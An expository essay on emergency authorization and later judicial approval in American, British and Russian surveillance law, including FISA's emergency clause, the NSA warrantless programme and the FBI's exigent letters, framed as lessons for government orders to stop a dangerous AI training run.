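# Urgent authorization and later approval in surveillance law, and what they offer for stopping a dangerous AI training run

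## What an urgent authorization is and what a later review can decide

Surveillance laws usually require an independent judge to approve an interception before the state begins it. Most also make an exception for emergencies, in which an official may order the interception at once and a judge examines the order within hours or days. Congress put such an exception into American wiretap law in 1968 and another into the law on foreign intelligence in 1978. Britain has one for its police and intelligence agencies. The emergency powers over AI systems proposed in 2026 raise the same problem of how the state can act quickly and still answer to someone independent.

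The British government's *Interception of communications code of practice*, its guidance for agencies that apply for warrants, gives a typical case. Investigators suspect someone of selling military-grade weapons illegally. The suspect needs no visa, booked late, and will land in the UK in 24 hours for a two-day stay. Calls and messages during the visit could reveal the suspect's associates in the country, but an ordinary application can take longer than the visit itself. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court requires the government to submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling, except in emergencies. On that timetable, the ruling would come about four days after the suspect left.

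Prior authorization is approval by an independent judge or commissioner before the state acts. Urgent authorization is permission that an official gives without prior independent approval, because waiting would defeat the purpose. Retrospective approval is an independent decision, after action has begun, on whether the urgent authorization was justified and whether it may continue. Several laws let the reviewer make only part of this decision.

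In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA Court) reviews foreign-intelligence cases. It consists of eleven federal district judges designated by the Chief Justice, and it hears the government's applications in secret. One judge is on duty in Washington each week, and at least three must live in the area so that someone can deal with an emergency. In Britain, the reviewers are Judicial Commissioners, serving or former senior judges who belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). Under what IPCO's *Useful Definitions* calls the "double-lock", a minister or senior officer decides to issue a warrant and a commissioner must then approve the decision.

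### The five parts of an urgent procedure

Every urgent procedure has a trigger, an official who may act, a notice to the reviewer, a deadline for review, and a consequence if the reviewer refuses. A legislator can make each one strict or loose independently, so a procedure with a very short deadline may still have a trigger that covers almost anything.

The trigger is the condition that makes a case urgent. The British *Interception of communications code of practice* treats a case as urgent if officials could not reasonably get a commissioner's approval in the time available. It describes two kinds of urgent case. One is an imminent threat to life or of serious harm, such as a kidnapping. The other is an opportunity that will soon pass, such as a shipment of drugs about to enter the country, even if nobody is in immediate danger. The arms dealer's visit is a case of the second kind.

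On this test, urgency depends on the speed of the reviewer as well as on events. If a commissioner can answer within two hours, a case that leaves officials six hours is not urgent. A government can therefore reduce the number of emergencies by making judges easier to reach, without changing the trigger. Officials can also create an emergency by delaying. The code addresses this for one kind of warrant, those that also need the Prime Minister's approval, such as warrants for the communications of members of Parliament. Officials should take all reasonable steps to keep an expected application for such a warrant from becoming urgent.

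The Russian law that the European Court of Human Rights examined in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) set much looser conditions for urgent authorization. In criminal cases, the police needed an immediate danger that someone would commit a serious offence. In cases involving national, military, economic or ecological security, they needed only information about events or activities that endangered that security, and the danger did not have to be immediate or serious.

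The law's choice of who may authorize urgent surveillance determines who is accountable for it. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the Attorney General authorizes it, and must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days, as the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* provides. In Britain, a senior official may sign an urgent interception warrant after briefing the minister orally. The commissioner then reviews the warrant using a written record of that briefing, which should include any notes from the time and any questions the minister raised. Without that record, the commissioner would have only a justification that officials wrote afterwards.

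Notice is the message to the reviewer that the official has acted. It is separate from the application for approval and can come much earlier. Russian officials had to inform a judge within 24 hours of starting. Early notice makes it harder for an agency to begin an interception, find nothing, and stop without leaving a record outside its own files. The section of British law on urgent interception, *Approval of warrants issued in urgent cases*, requires the person who issued the warrant to inform a commissioner but sets no separate deadline for doing so.

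A review deadline can limit either the time officials have to ask for approval or the time the reviewer has to decide. FISA gives officials seven days to ask, while Britain gives a commissioner three working days after the day of issue to decide. A good deadline rule also specifies what happens if time runs out without a decision. In Russia the interception had to stop after 48 hours without a judge's authorization, and under FISA emergency surveillance ends after seven days without an order. A British urgent warrant lapses after five working days unless the minister renews it, and a commissioner must approve the renewal. In all three systems, an official who fails to get an answer loses the power to continue. If surveillance could continue without a decision, officials would gain by delaying the review.

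A short operation can end before the deadline for reviewing it. Suppose the minister issues the warrant against the arms dealer on a Thursday, and the dealer arrives on Friday and leaves on Sunday. The commissioner has until the end of Tuesday to review the warrant. By then the interception is over, and an order to stop it would have no effect.

The fifth part, the consequence of refusal, is therefore important. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the British statute on interception and state hacking, the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can after a refusal, and the commissioner may set conditions on the use of the material or order its destruction. What the agency did before the refusal stays lawful, as does anything it could not reasonably halt in time. A minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the head of IPCO, to reconsider the refusal of an ordinary warrant,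 but not of an urgent one. With an urgent warrant, the minister may only ask the head of IPCO to review another commissioner's decision about the material.

### Three questions for the reviewer

A reviewer who receives an urgent case could answer any of three questions: whether there was an emergency, whether the ordinary legal grounds for surveillance were met, and what happens to whatever the state has gained. The answers are independent of one another. Police may have excellent evidence or hardly any, whether or not there is an emergency.

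If the reviewer may consider only the ordinary grounds, police can avoid prior authorization whenever their evidence is strong. In an invented example, police have had strong evidence against a smuggler for three weeks but have not applied for a warrant. On a Friday evening their chief declares an emergency, and officers start listening. On Monday a judge finds the evidence sufficient and approves. She has no reason to ask why the police didn't apply earlier, and the law wouldn't let her act on the answer. The police can repeat this in every strong case, and the yearly figures will show a perfect rate of approval.

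This smuggler probably lost nothing, since the judge would have approved the warrant anyway. Checking the ordinary grounds is also useful because it exposes officials who declare emergencies on thin evidence, but only after they have listened. Prior authorization is meant to ensure that somebody other than the police decides which cases are strong before the intrusion. A judge who cannot examine whether there was an emergency cannot protect that requirement.

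The Russian procedure came close to the invented case. The judge could only decide whether to let the interception continue beyond 48 hours. The European Court of Human Rights found that he could not assess whether officials had been justified in using the urgent procedure, or decide whether they should keep or destroy what they had collected in the first 48 hours. The court concluded that Russian law did not provide effective judicial review of the urgent procedure, and contrasted the Russian procedure with a Bulgarian one that it had earlier found compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The court also had notes from Russian district courts and figures for 2009 to 2013, which indicated that judges in everyday practice did not check even the ordinary requirement of a reasonable suspicion against the person.

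American and British law give the reviewer more power, though in different areas, and British law also varies with the kind of surveillance. The *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* still governs what it calls intrusive surveillance by the police, which mostly means hidden microphones and cameras in homes and private vehicles. For this kind of surveillance, the commissioner has a power over urgency that the 2016 rules on interception do not list.

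| Procedure | Was there an emergency? | Were the ordinary grounds met? | What happens to the material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian interception, as the European Court of Human Rights found it | Judge has no power to decide | Judge decides only whether interception may continue | Judge has no power to decide |
| Emergency surveillance under FISA, in the U.S. Code | Absent from the judge's list of findings | Yes | Statute restricts its use if no order follows |
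| British interception under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* | Absent from the list of matters for review | Yes | Commissioner may order destruction or set conditions |
| British police surveillance under the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* | Yes, and the commissioner may quash | Yes | Commissioner may order destruction after quashing |

Under FISA, the Attorney General must reasonably determine that an emergency exists before authorizing emergency surveillance. The judge who later receives the application must find probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis in fact, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone line or other facility in question. She must also find that a federal officer made the application with the Attorney General's approval, that the application is complete, and that it contains adequate rules for limiting what agencies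 keep and share about Americans. The statute does not require her to decide whether there was an emergency, though she might still raise the matter.

British interception law has a similar gap. Under *Approval of warrants by Judicial Commissioners*, a commissioner reviews whether the warrant is necessary and whether the intrusion is proportionate to its aim. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, which English courts use to test whether an official's decision was lawful and rational without simply making the decision again. The statute treats urgency only as the opinion of the person who issued the warrant, who must have "considered that there was an urgent need". IPCO's own account of the double lock also describes the commissioners' task as a review of necessity and proportionality. Commissioners may ask for more information before deciding, and in practice could use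 that to press officials about the urgency, but this is weaker than a power to annul a warrant for lack of urgency.

The power in the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* is of that stronger kind. A commissioner may quash an urgent authorization if, when the officer granted it, there were no reasonable grounds for believing that the case was urgent. The commissioner must therefore judge urgency as of the time of the grant, even if the recording later produced useful evidence or the feared emergency never happened. The commissioner may backdate the quashing to the time of the grant and then order the police to destroy records of what they learned after that time. A large exception protects records required for pending criminal or civil proceedings.

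American and British law differ in who decides what happens to the collected material. FISA contains a use bar, a rule that information from an emergency authorization may not serve as evidence if the court refuses approval. The bar applies automatically, with further limits on information about Americans and an exception for threats of death or serious injury. Under the British interception rules, the commissioner has discretion and must consider what the "affected parties" have to say. These are the person who issued the warrant and the person it was addressed to, usually the head of the agency. They do not include the person whose calls were intercepted, because the operation is secret, so nobody in the procedure has an interest in arguing for destruction. The American bar does not depend on anyone making that argument, but neither rule can undo what investigators have already learned.

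### Training runs and checkpoints

A training run is the period of computation, often weeks or months on thousands of chips, in which a developer produces an AI model. The computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its performance, and at intervals they save a checkpoint, a copy from which the run can resume. A government might need to stop a run quickly for two reasons. The model can acquire new abilities as the run continues, possibly between safety tests. Someone could also copy a checkpoint's files to another site in hours, and halting the original run would then no longer contain the model. It is uncertain how often either danger would leave too little time for a judge to rule first. Checkpoints make a brief halt easier to reverse than a wiretap. If a reviewer rejected a stop order, a binding government order to pause or end a run, the developer could resume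 from the last checkpoint, having lost some days and the cost of idle chips.

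## American emergency wiretaps from 1968 to 2008

In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects telephone conversations against government listening without a warrant. A year later, Congress allowed federal and state investigators to tap telephones in serious criminal cases if a judge first issued an order. The same law contained the first American emergency wiretap clause, 18 U.S.C. 2518(7), which let investigators start without the order and apply for it within 48 hours.

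The 1968 clause covered emergencies involving conspiracies that threatened national security or were characteristic of organized crime. It did not require anyone to be in danger. In 1984 Congress added immediate danger of death or serious injury as a further ground. An officer specially designated by the Attorney General or by a state or local chief prosecutor made the decision. That officer had to reasonably determine that the interception could not wait and that a judge would have grounds to approve it, but did not have to tell a judge that it had begun. If the police ended the interception without getting an order, the law treated the recordings as illegally obtained.

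The 1968 law did not cover wiretaps for foreign intelligence, which presidents continued to order on their own authority. In 1972 the Supreme Court required a judge's approval for security wiretaps on domestic groups, but it did not decide whether the same rule applied to foreign powers and their agents. A Senate investigation in 1975 and 1976 showed that several administrations had used national-security wiretaps against journalists, political opponents and civil-rights leaders. Congress passed FISA in response.

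FISA took away a power that the Attorney General had been able to use immediately, which helps explain why it needed an emergency clause. Together with the criminal wiretap law, it became the exclusive means of electronic surveillance inside the country. Officials who went outside the law faced up to five years in prison, according to an edition of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* from before the 2001 changes. Without an emergency clause, an official who learned in the evening of an important call that night would have had to miss the call or commit a crime. Judges were also harder to reach than they are now, because the court's seven members came from seven different judicial circuits and the statute did not require any of them to live near Washington.

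The 1968 clause was an obvious model for FISA's emergency provision, which was stricter. Only the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General could authorize an emergency wiretap, a judge had to be told immediately, and the application was due within 24 hours.

### The FISA clause step by step

The Attorney General first finds that an emergency exists, meaning that officials need the surveillance before they could "with due diligence" obtain an order, and that the factual basis for an ordinary order already exists. The diligence requirement excludes, at least on paper, an emergency that officials created by delaying the application.

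Because of this second finding, the clause changes only the timing of approval. The Attorney General needs the same facts that a judge would need for an ordinary order, which requires the probable cause described earlier about both the target and the telephone line. To be an agent of a foreign power, an American must generally have knowingly done something, such as preparing an act of international terrorism or helping someone else prepare it.

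Suppose the FBI hears one evening that a man in Chicago will call a bomb-maker abroad at midnight. If agents already have good evidence that the man belongs to a terrorist group and uses the telephone they want to tap, the Attorney General can authorize the wiretap in time for them to hear the call. If they have only an anonymous tip, the Attorney General cannot authorize it, even though the call is just as urgent, because no judge could have approved the wiretap on those facts.

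The Attorney General or a designated official must inform a FISA Court judge at the time of authorization. The judge does not approve anything at this stage, and the clause gives the judge no power to stop the surveillance. In the original text, the government then had to apply to the same judge, who could compare the written application with what the official had said on the telephone. The current U.S. Code requires only an application to a judge of the court, so a different judge may receive it.

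The application must contain everything that an ordinary one does, including a sworn statement of the facts, the Attorney General's approval, and a certification by a senior national-security official that the government is seeking foreign intelligence and cannot reasonably get it by normal investigation. The government must file it as soon as practicable and no later than the fixed deadline. Meanwhile, officials must follow the ordinary limits on handling information about Americans.

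If no judge has approved the surveillance, it must end at the earliest of three events:

- the government obtains the information it was looking for;
- the judge denies the application;
- the period allowed by the statute runs out.

Once an agency has heard the call it was listening for, it cannot use the rest of the emergency period to listen for anything else. A judge who refuses an application must give written reasons. The government may not take the same application to another judge of the same court, but it can appeal to a special court of review.

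The use bar applies if a judge refuses the order or if officials stop the surveillance without ever getting one, so they cannot keep their evidence usable by stopping before a judge reviews the case. Neither the information nor any evidence derived from it may enter a federal, state or local trial, hearing or other official proceeding. Outside such proceedings, federal officials may not use or disclose what they learned about an American without that person's consent. The Attorney General may lift this last restriction if the information indicates a threat of death or serious bodily harm.

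The bar has two weaknesses. First, its restriction on use outside official proceedings protects only "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, so it does not stop an intelligence agency from using what it learned about a foreign visitor, even after a judge has found that the surveillance had no proper basis. Second, the Attorney General, who authorized the surveillance, also decides whether the exception for threats to life applies. The current text adds a duty to assess compliance with the bar, which also falls to the Attorney General.

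Under a separate provision, if no order follows an emergency authorization, the judge must have notice served on any American named in the application, and may extend it to other Americans the government overheard if justice requires. The notice discloses the application, how long the surveillance lasted, and whether it produced information. The government can ask in secret to delay the notice for up to 90 days, and can then ask the judge to drop it. This provision later became important in the dispute over the clause.

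### From 24 hours to seven days

The 24-hour limit lasted until December 28, 2001, when an annual intelligence law raised it to 72 hours in the emergency provisions for wiretaps and physical searches. The Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1994-2006* lists the change under "technical amendments." House and Senate negotiators explained that the government needed enough time to prepare an application without extraordinary effort by its staff.

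In July 2008 Congress extended the period to seven days. The George W. Bush administration had proposed this in April 2007, again because officials needed time to prepare an application that was accurate, had the senior approvals and would satisfy the court.

| Emergency power under FISA | Created | First deadline | From December 2001 | From July 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic surveillance | 1978 | 24 hours | 72 hours | 7 days |
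| Physical searches | 1994 | 24 hours | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Devices that record numbers dialled and received | 1998 | 48 hours | 48 hours | 7 days |

Both extensions addressed delay inside the executive branch. Congress had dealt with access to judges separately in October 2001, when it enlarged the FISA Court to its present size and required three of its judges to live near Washington. A longer application deadline also lets the government listen for longer without a court's decision. Since 2008 it has been able to do so for up to seven times as long as Congress allowed in 1978, although it must still apply as soon as practicable.

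Neither extension helped officials start surveillance sooner, because the Attorney General must still be satisfied about the facts before it begins. The extensions only gave the government more time afterwards to write up those facts and file them.

In 2015, Congress added an emergency rule for when a foreigner whom an agency is lawfully monitoring abroad enters the United States. The head of the agency may continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours if they find that a gap would pose a threat of death or serious bodily harm. The agency must promptly notify the Attorney General and request an ordinary emergency authorization as soon as practicable. This rule is much narrower than the 1978 emergency clause, which covers any foreign intelligence that officials would otherwise lose.

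### The surge after September 2001

Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 4, 2003, that he had approved more than 170 emergency authorizations since the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*, other attorneys general had approved 47 in the previous 20 years.

"More than triple" compares totals and so understates the change. Ashcroft's figure covers a little under 18 months, an average of nine or ten authorizations a month. His predecessors had averaged about one every five months, so the monthly rate rose nearly fiftyfold.

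The two figures are not perfectly comparable. Both combine electronic surveillance with physical searches, but FISA had no emergency clause for searches until the law of October 1994, so for more than half of the earlier period the 47 could include only electronic surveillance. The starting date is also uncertain. Twenty years before the hearing was 1983, but the original clause dates from 1978. If the 47 go back to 1978, the earlier average falls from about 2.4 a year to about two. These differences could explain only a small part of the increase.

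The figures count authorizations, so they do not show how many people or telephones the government monitored. They also leave out the telephone records that the FBI began to obtain in these years through informal "exigent letters".

The government was investigating many more terrorism suspects, and from December 2001 it had three days instead of one to prepare each application. The totals do not show how much each change mattered, or whether the emergencies were genuine. The Los Angeles Times reported that the court almost always granted the applications, but, as the first section explained, FISA does not require the judge to decide whether there was an emergency. Civil-liberties groups worried that the government was using FISA for ordinary criminal cases. They could not check, because the law required the Justice Department to publish only its total number of applications and their outcomes,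 not a separate count of emergency cases.

The surge shows that the department could use the clause often. It issued an emergency authorization about every three days, on average, while the NSA was running a programme that used neither the clause nor the court.

### A programme outside the court

President Bush first authorized that programme in October 2001. It allowed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to monitor certain calls and emails into and out of the United States without an order from the FISA Court. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, and the administration then began calling it the Terrorist Surveillance Program.

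The fullest public defence came in 2006, when the Justice Department answered written questions from the House Judiciary Committee and its chairman, James Sensenbrenner. *Responses to Questions from Chairman Sensenbrenner* described a programme limited to communications with one end outside the United States. NSA officers had to find probable cause to believe that at least one party was a member or agent of al Qaeda or an affiliated group. They made that decision themselves, without needing the Attorney General's approval for a particular interception or a judge's approval before or after it.

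About every 45 days, the President decided whether to renew the programme, after lawyers and intelligence officials had examined the threat and the safeguards. The NSA's lawyers and inspector general also monitored how it worked. But each renewal covered the whole programme, and everyone involved belonged to the executive branch. The FISA Court's presiding judge learned of the programme in early 2002, months after it began. Under the emergency clause, a judge would have heard of each decision as the Attorney General made it.

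The administration's legal case did not depend on the emergency clause. FISA made it a crime to conduct electronic surveillance "except as authorized by statute", and the department argued that Congress had passed such a statute on September 14, 2001. That resolution allowed the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks. It did not mention surveillance, but the department pointed out that it did not mention detention either, and that in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) five Supreme Court justices had still read it to permit detaining an enemy fighter. The department said that intercepting the enemy's messages was just as normal a part of war.

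The department also claimed that the Constitution gave the President this power and that Congress could not remove it. It relied on a 2002 opinion in which FISA's court of review took such a power "for granted". The Congressional Research Service had objected that the earlier decisions behind this remark concerned surveillance from before FISA. The 2002 case was also about the conditions under which intelligence officers and prosecutors could work together, not about the President's power.

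Critics pointed to the text of FISA. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, wrote to Congress that the programme defied an explicit prohibition. Even in wartime, FISA allowed surveillance without a court order for only 15 days after Congress declared war. The critics took this as proof that Congress had considered war and still limited how long the President could act without the court. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales replied that Congress could not have expected all such surveillance to stop after 15 days. In his reading, the 15 days gave Congress time to pass a special authorization, and the resolution on force was that authorization.

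That reply is hard to reconcile with Congress's decision to amend FISA in October 2001 and again in December, when it tripled the emergency deadline. Congress had little reason to adjust these procedures for terrorism cases if it believed that it had already freed the President from them in the fight against al Qaeda. The department answered that FISA still governed other terrorist groups and other kinds of intelligence, and that the amendments repaired general faults in the law. This is possible, but it requires Congress to have made a very large exception in September without mentioning it, and then to have passed much smaller changes that autumn.

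### Whether the emergency clause was too slow

The Democratic members of the House committee asked why the administration had not used the emergency clause. The department replied in *Responses to Questions from Chairman Sensenbrenner* that the clause did not let the government start surveillance at once, contrary to what many people believed. Gonzales made the same case to the Senate in February 2006.

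The Attorney General had to be satisfied about the facts before authorizing a wiretap, and collecting those facts took time. NSA intelligence officers, NSA lawyers and Justice Department lawyers reviewed each case in turn, and each group had to be satisfied before the next began. The department then had to file a full application within 72 hours of every authorization. If the court refused the application, it might notify the Americans whom the government had overheard and so expose an operation. Gonzales argued that even a short delay could be the difference between stopping an attack and missing it.

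The point about the facts is correct, and critics were wrong to describe the clause as permission to listen first and find reasons later. The point about layers of review is weaker. The statute requires a reasonable determination by the Attorney General, a term it defines to include the Deputy Attorney General, but it does not require three earlier rounds of approval by different groups. The Justice Department said it used these layers to reduce the risk of a refusal. It could have kept lawyers on duty beside the NSA's officers or had the groups examine urgent cases together. Some delay would have remained, but much of what Gonzales described came from the department's own practice.

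The risk of disclosure was smaller than the department suggested. A judge would first have to refuse the application, which rarely happened. The government could then ask the judge to delay the notice for 90 days and, after that, to drop it by showing that secrecy was still necessary. Any notice that was sent would reveal little beyond the existence and dates of the surveillance, although that could be enough to alert a terrorist suspect.

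Preparing applications was a more serious problem. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA was monitoring up to 500 people in the United States at any one time under the programme, and that the list kept changing. Ashcroft's 170 authorizations had taken almost 18 months. Even if the department had managed several times that number, it would have needed many more lawyers to prepare a complete application for every new name within 72 hours. But the difficulty was the volume of cases to write up rather than a lack of time before each telephone call, and Congress could have eased it by providing more staff or simpler forms.

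An earlier statement by the department also counts against Gonzales. In July 2002 James Baker, who headed the office that prepared FISA applications, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the change from 24 to 72 hours had allowed the government to make full and effective use of the emergency provisions. The secret programme was then about nine months old. Baker's statement does not prove that the clause could have handled the NSA's cases, and he may have been thinking only of the FBI's. But it gave senators no reason to think the clause was failing.

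When asked why it had not sought a change in the law, the administration said that a public debate would have revealed the NSA's capabilities to al Qaeda. According to the department, the consensus in discussions with members of Congress was that more specific legislation was unlikely, if not impossible, without such disclosures. That concern has some force for a law describing the programme, but much less for a general change, such as a simpler emergency application. Congress had passed a general change of this kind in December 2001 without revealing any operation.

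Another explanation is that speed was only part of the problem. In December 2005 General Michael Hayden, who had directed the NSA when the programme began, said that it used a "subtly softer trigger" than FISA. If the NSA was acting on weaker evidence, the emergency clause could not have helped, because it requires the same facts as an ordinary order. The department denied that the standard was lower and said that the NSA's test, "reasonable grounds to believe", was another name for probable cause. But when the committee's Democrats asked whether the standard was identical to FISA's, the department restated the programme's test and noted that FISA also used probable cause, without saying that the two were identical.

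The two tests differ in at least one respect. FISA requires probable cause about both the target and the telephone line or other facility, while the department's description of the programme mentions only the person at one end of the communication. The department also repeatedly listed "who makes the probable cause determination" as an advantage over FISA, and that has little to do with the length of a deadline. The programme let intelligence officers make a decision that FISA gives to the Attorney General in an emergency and to a judge soon afterwards.

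### The court's rulings of 2007

A FISA Court judge tested part of this dispute on January 10, 2007, by issuing orders that brought the surveillance under the court's authority. A week later Gonzales wrote to senators that the President would not renew the programme. He said the new orders would allow the necessary speed and agility, and that they were complex and had taken considerable work. He added that the government had been exploring ways to obtain the court's approval since the spring of 2005, before the programme became public.

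In the orders, the judge made a broad finding about al Qaeda's use of international communications links, and NSA officers continued to decide which telephone numbers and email addresses met the standard, as they had under the programme. When the government asked for a renewal in the spring, another judge, Roger Vinson, refused to accept this arrangement for foreign targets. He read FISA as requiring the court itself to find probable cause for the particular numbers and addresses.

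In May Vinson approved a narrower arrangement, which relied in part on a provision for targets who change telephones. The U.S. Code allows the government, under some orders, to begin monitoring a newly discovered line without first returning to the court. Within ten days, it must tell the court what the new line is and why it believed the target was using it. The court may extend this deadline to as many as 60 days for good cause. This is a form of retrospective review within an order a judge has already approved. For surveillance of a group that uses many telephones, it works better than a separate emergency authorization for each one, because the judge has examined the case against the target in advance.

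The rulings support the critics on speed and partly support the administration on scale. Gonzales had said that working through the court would make the surveillance too slow, but he accepted the January orders as fast enough. The government could have sought something like them years earlier and used the emergency clause for its most urgent cases in the meantime. But Vinson's decision shows that FISA, as Congress had written it, did not allow a programme in which NSA officers chose the targets. After his ruling, the NSA had fewer foreign targets under surveillance than it wanted, because each now needed a case that would satisfy a judge. The emergency clause would not have removed that requirement.

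The record does not show that the programme's extra speed prevented an attack. Hayden said it had helped to detect and prevent attacks, and FBI Director Robert Mueller called its leads valuable. In 2009, however, the inspectors general of five agencies reported that many officials had difficulty naming specific cases in which it had contributed to a success. Their difficulty weakens Hayden's claim but does not refute it, because much of the evidence remains secret.

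The administration raised the problem of volume with Congress. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, said in August 2007 that an application for a single telephone number took about 200 hours of work. That month Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the government conduct surveillance without individual court orders when the targets were reasonably believed to be abroad. It lapsed in February 2008.

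The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 provided a lasting replacement. Its section 702 lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify broad categories of surveillance of foreigners abroad for up to a year. The FISA Court reviews the certification and the rules for choosing targets and handling information, but it does not approve each target. Under an emergency clause, the two officials may begin surveillance before the court has ruled if waiting would mean losing important intelligence, but they must submit their certification within seven days.

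The same act declared that only an express statute could authorize electronic surveillance outside FISA and the criminal wiretap law, which ruled out future arguments like the one based on the resolution on force. It also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with the earlier programme. A federal appeals court had dismissed a separate challenge in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had monitored them. No appellate court ever decided whether the programme had been lawful. Section 702 does not allow the government to target people inside the United States, so the emergency clause of 1978 remained the way to begin urgent surveillance of them, now with seven days to apply for a court order.

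## The FBI's exigent letters, 2003 to 2010

When the government uses FISA's emergency clause to listen to calls, it must ask a judge for approval within days. Telephone records have less protection, and the FBI can obtain them without a judge. They list the numbers on each call and its date, time and length, but not what anyone said. Between 2002 and 2006, FBI agents often skipped even the procedure the law required for these records. They instead used exigent letters to ask telephone companies for records at once because of an emergency, and promised to send a subpoena or other legal process later.

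The Electronic Communications Privacy Act forbids telephone companies from giving customer records to the government, with a few exceptions. In a terrorism or espionage investigation, the FBI can issue a national security letter, a written demand in which a senior official certifies that the records are relevant. The company must comply, and the FBI needs no court order or court review (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2007). A separate rule, 18 U.S.C. 2702, lets a company hand over records voluntarily in an emergency that threatens someone's life.

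The Inspector General, who investigates the FBI and other parts of the Justice Department, exposed the exigent letters in *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) and reported a fuller investigation in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010).

### How the practice worked

The practice began in New York after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In early 2002 a telephone company placed an analyst with direct access to the company's databases in the FBI's office there. The Inspector General called this company Company A and two others B and C, because their names are classified. Federal prosecutors worked in the same office, and agents could quickly get a grand jury subpoena from them to give the analyst. After the prosecutors moved out, agents began giving him a letter instead. The agent who signed the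 first one, in November 2002, described the letters as "placeholders", and the New York office did serve the subpoenas afterwards.

In 2003 agents and an analyst from New York brought the letter to the Communications Analysis Unit, a new office at FBI headquarters that examined telephone numbers for the rest of the bureau. The unit kept the wording, although it worked mostly on international terrorism, where the FBI usually used national security letters. Its staff had no authority to sign national security letters or open investigations. Almost all of the unit's letters stated that subpoenas had already gone to the U.S. Attorney's Office, but in most cases nobody had asked for one.

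A typical request went as follows:

1. An FBI field office or headquarters team asked the unit about a telephone number.
2. A member of the unit passed the number to the company's employee, who sat in the same open office and had an FBI email account.
3. The employee searched the company's database and handed over the records, usually on a disc.
4. The unit loaded the records into an FBI database, normally without checking them against the request.
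5. An agent signed an exigent letter, sometimes only after receiving the records.
6. The unit asked the team that had wanted the records to produce a national security letter or subpoena.

Company employees often wrote the letters. An analyst at Company A put an icon on his computer desktop so he could quickly produce a letter for an agent to sign. Only 77 of the unit's 722 letters gave a range of dates, so the FBI often received records for longer periods than it would have requested in a national security letter.

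The unit adopted the letter without consulting the FBI's lawyers. Glenn Rogers, the unit's first permanent chief, relied on a Company A analyst, who told him that lawyers for the company and the government had approved it. Two agents who had doubts recalled that Rogers gave them a similar assurance, though he did not remember the conversations. The Company C employee accepted his first letter because he trusted the agent and the unit. The Company B employee at first refused and asked for a national security letter. His supervisor told him to accept exigent letters but to make sure the FBI sent the legal process later.

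### How many requests, and how many emergencies

In 2007 the Inspector General reported at least 739 exigent letters covering about 3,000 telephone numbers. The 2010 investigation found 798 letters, 722 from the headquarters unit and 76 from other parts of the FBI. The unit sent the most in 2004, with 323 letters. The true total is probably higher, since investigators could find only 19 of the 50 or 60 letters that one New York agent estimated he had signed.

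The unit also requested records for more than 3,500 numbers by email, by telephone, in person or on post-it notes, without first providing even an exigent letter. In what the unit's staff called "sneak peeks", a company employee looked up a number and described the calls, or invited an agent to look at the screen. A Company A analyst said this happened daily. Company C's employee estimated that he had done it about 300 times in three years, nearly half of all the unit's requests to him. In *Statement of Glenn A. Fine* (2010), the Inspector General told a House subcommittee that a senior counterterrorism official had compared the arrangement to having a cash machine in the living room. In 2008 the Justice Department's legal advisers concluded that, unless one of the act's exceptions applied, a company could not even tell the FBI whether it served a particular customer or number.

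The Inspector General did not say how many requests concerned a real emergency, and the unit had not recorded its reasons. Agents did use the letters in kidnappings, bomb threats and a plot to set off explosives, but Fine testified that many were issued when there was no emergency. In one operation, the unit requested records for hundreds of phone numbers connected with a dead terrorist, and its supervisors said the circumstances were not exigent. In a leak investigation, an agent signed a letter for the records of *Washington Post* and *New York Times* reporters, although he could not recall being told of an emergency. Another agent, who signed 61 letters, said that when he was busy he just signed what analysts handed him.

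The unit had no written definition of "exigent". Rogers said the letters were for rapidly moving events that needed immediate attention, not only for threats to life. The Company A analyst who had introduced him to the letters took the word to mean that the FBI needed the records immediately, a definition that covered any request from an agent in a hurry.

The FBI often failed to send the legal process it had promised. In January 2005, Companies B and C were still waiting for it on 188 numbers, about two-thirds of the numbers the unit had sent them in 2004. The Inspector General calculated from Company B's lists that the FBI supplied legal process for about 25 percent of the requests outstanding between January and September 2005, and for about 30 percent of those outstanding between September 2005 and April 2006. These percentages cover only Company B's backlog, not all exigent letters.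 Company C's lists gave similar rates, and Company A provided no comparable information.

Agents in the unit explained that the teams requesting records had little motivation to do the paperwork once they had them. Some had already closed the case. In early 2005 the unit abandoned a database for tracking unfulfilled promises because its staff found it cumbersome. Unlike missing a deadline under FISA, breaking a promise to a telephone company had no consequences for the FBI, because it already had the records.

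### Blanket letters after the fact

FBI lawyers learned of the practice in December 2004 and did not stop it. An assistant general counsel believed the FBI could take the records first and issue a national security letter within 24 to 48 hours when lives were at stake. She knew that no specific provision allowed this. Her time limit resembled the one in the 1968 wiretap law, but that law required the government to apply to a judge.

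In the first half of 2005 Julie Thomas, the deputy general counsel for national security, signed seven national security letters for records that the FBI already had. None of the letters disclosed that fact, although the assistant general counsel had proposed disclosing it before Thomas signed the first. No FBI lawyer read the text of an exigent letter until May 2006. The assistant general counsel then changed the text to promise a national security letter instead of a subpoena, and let the unit keep using exigent letters.

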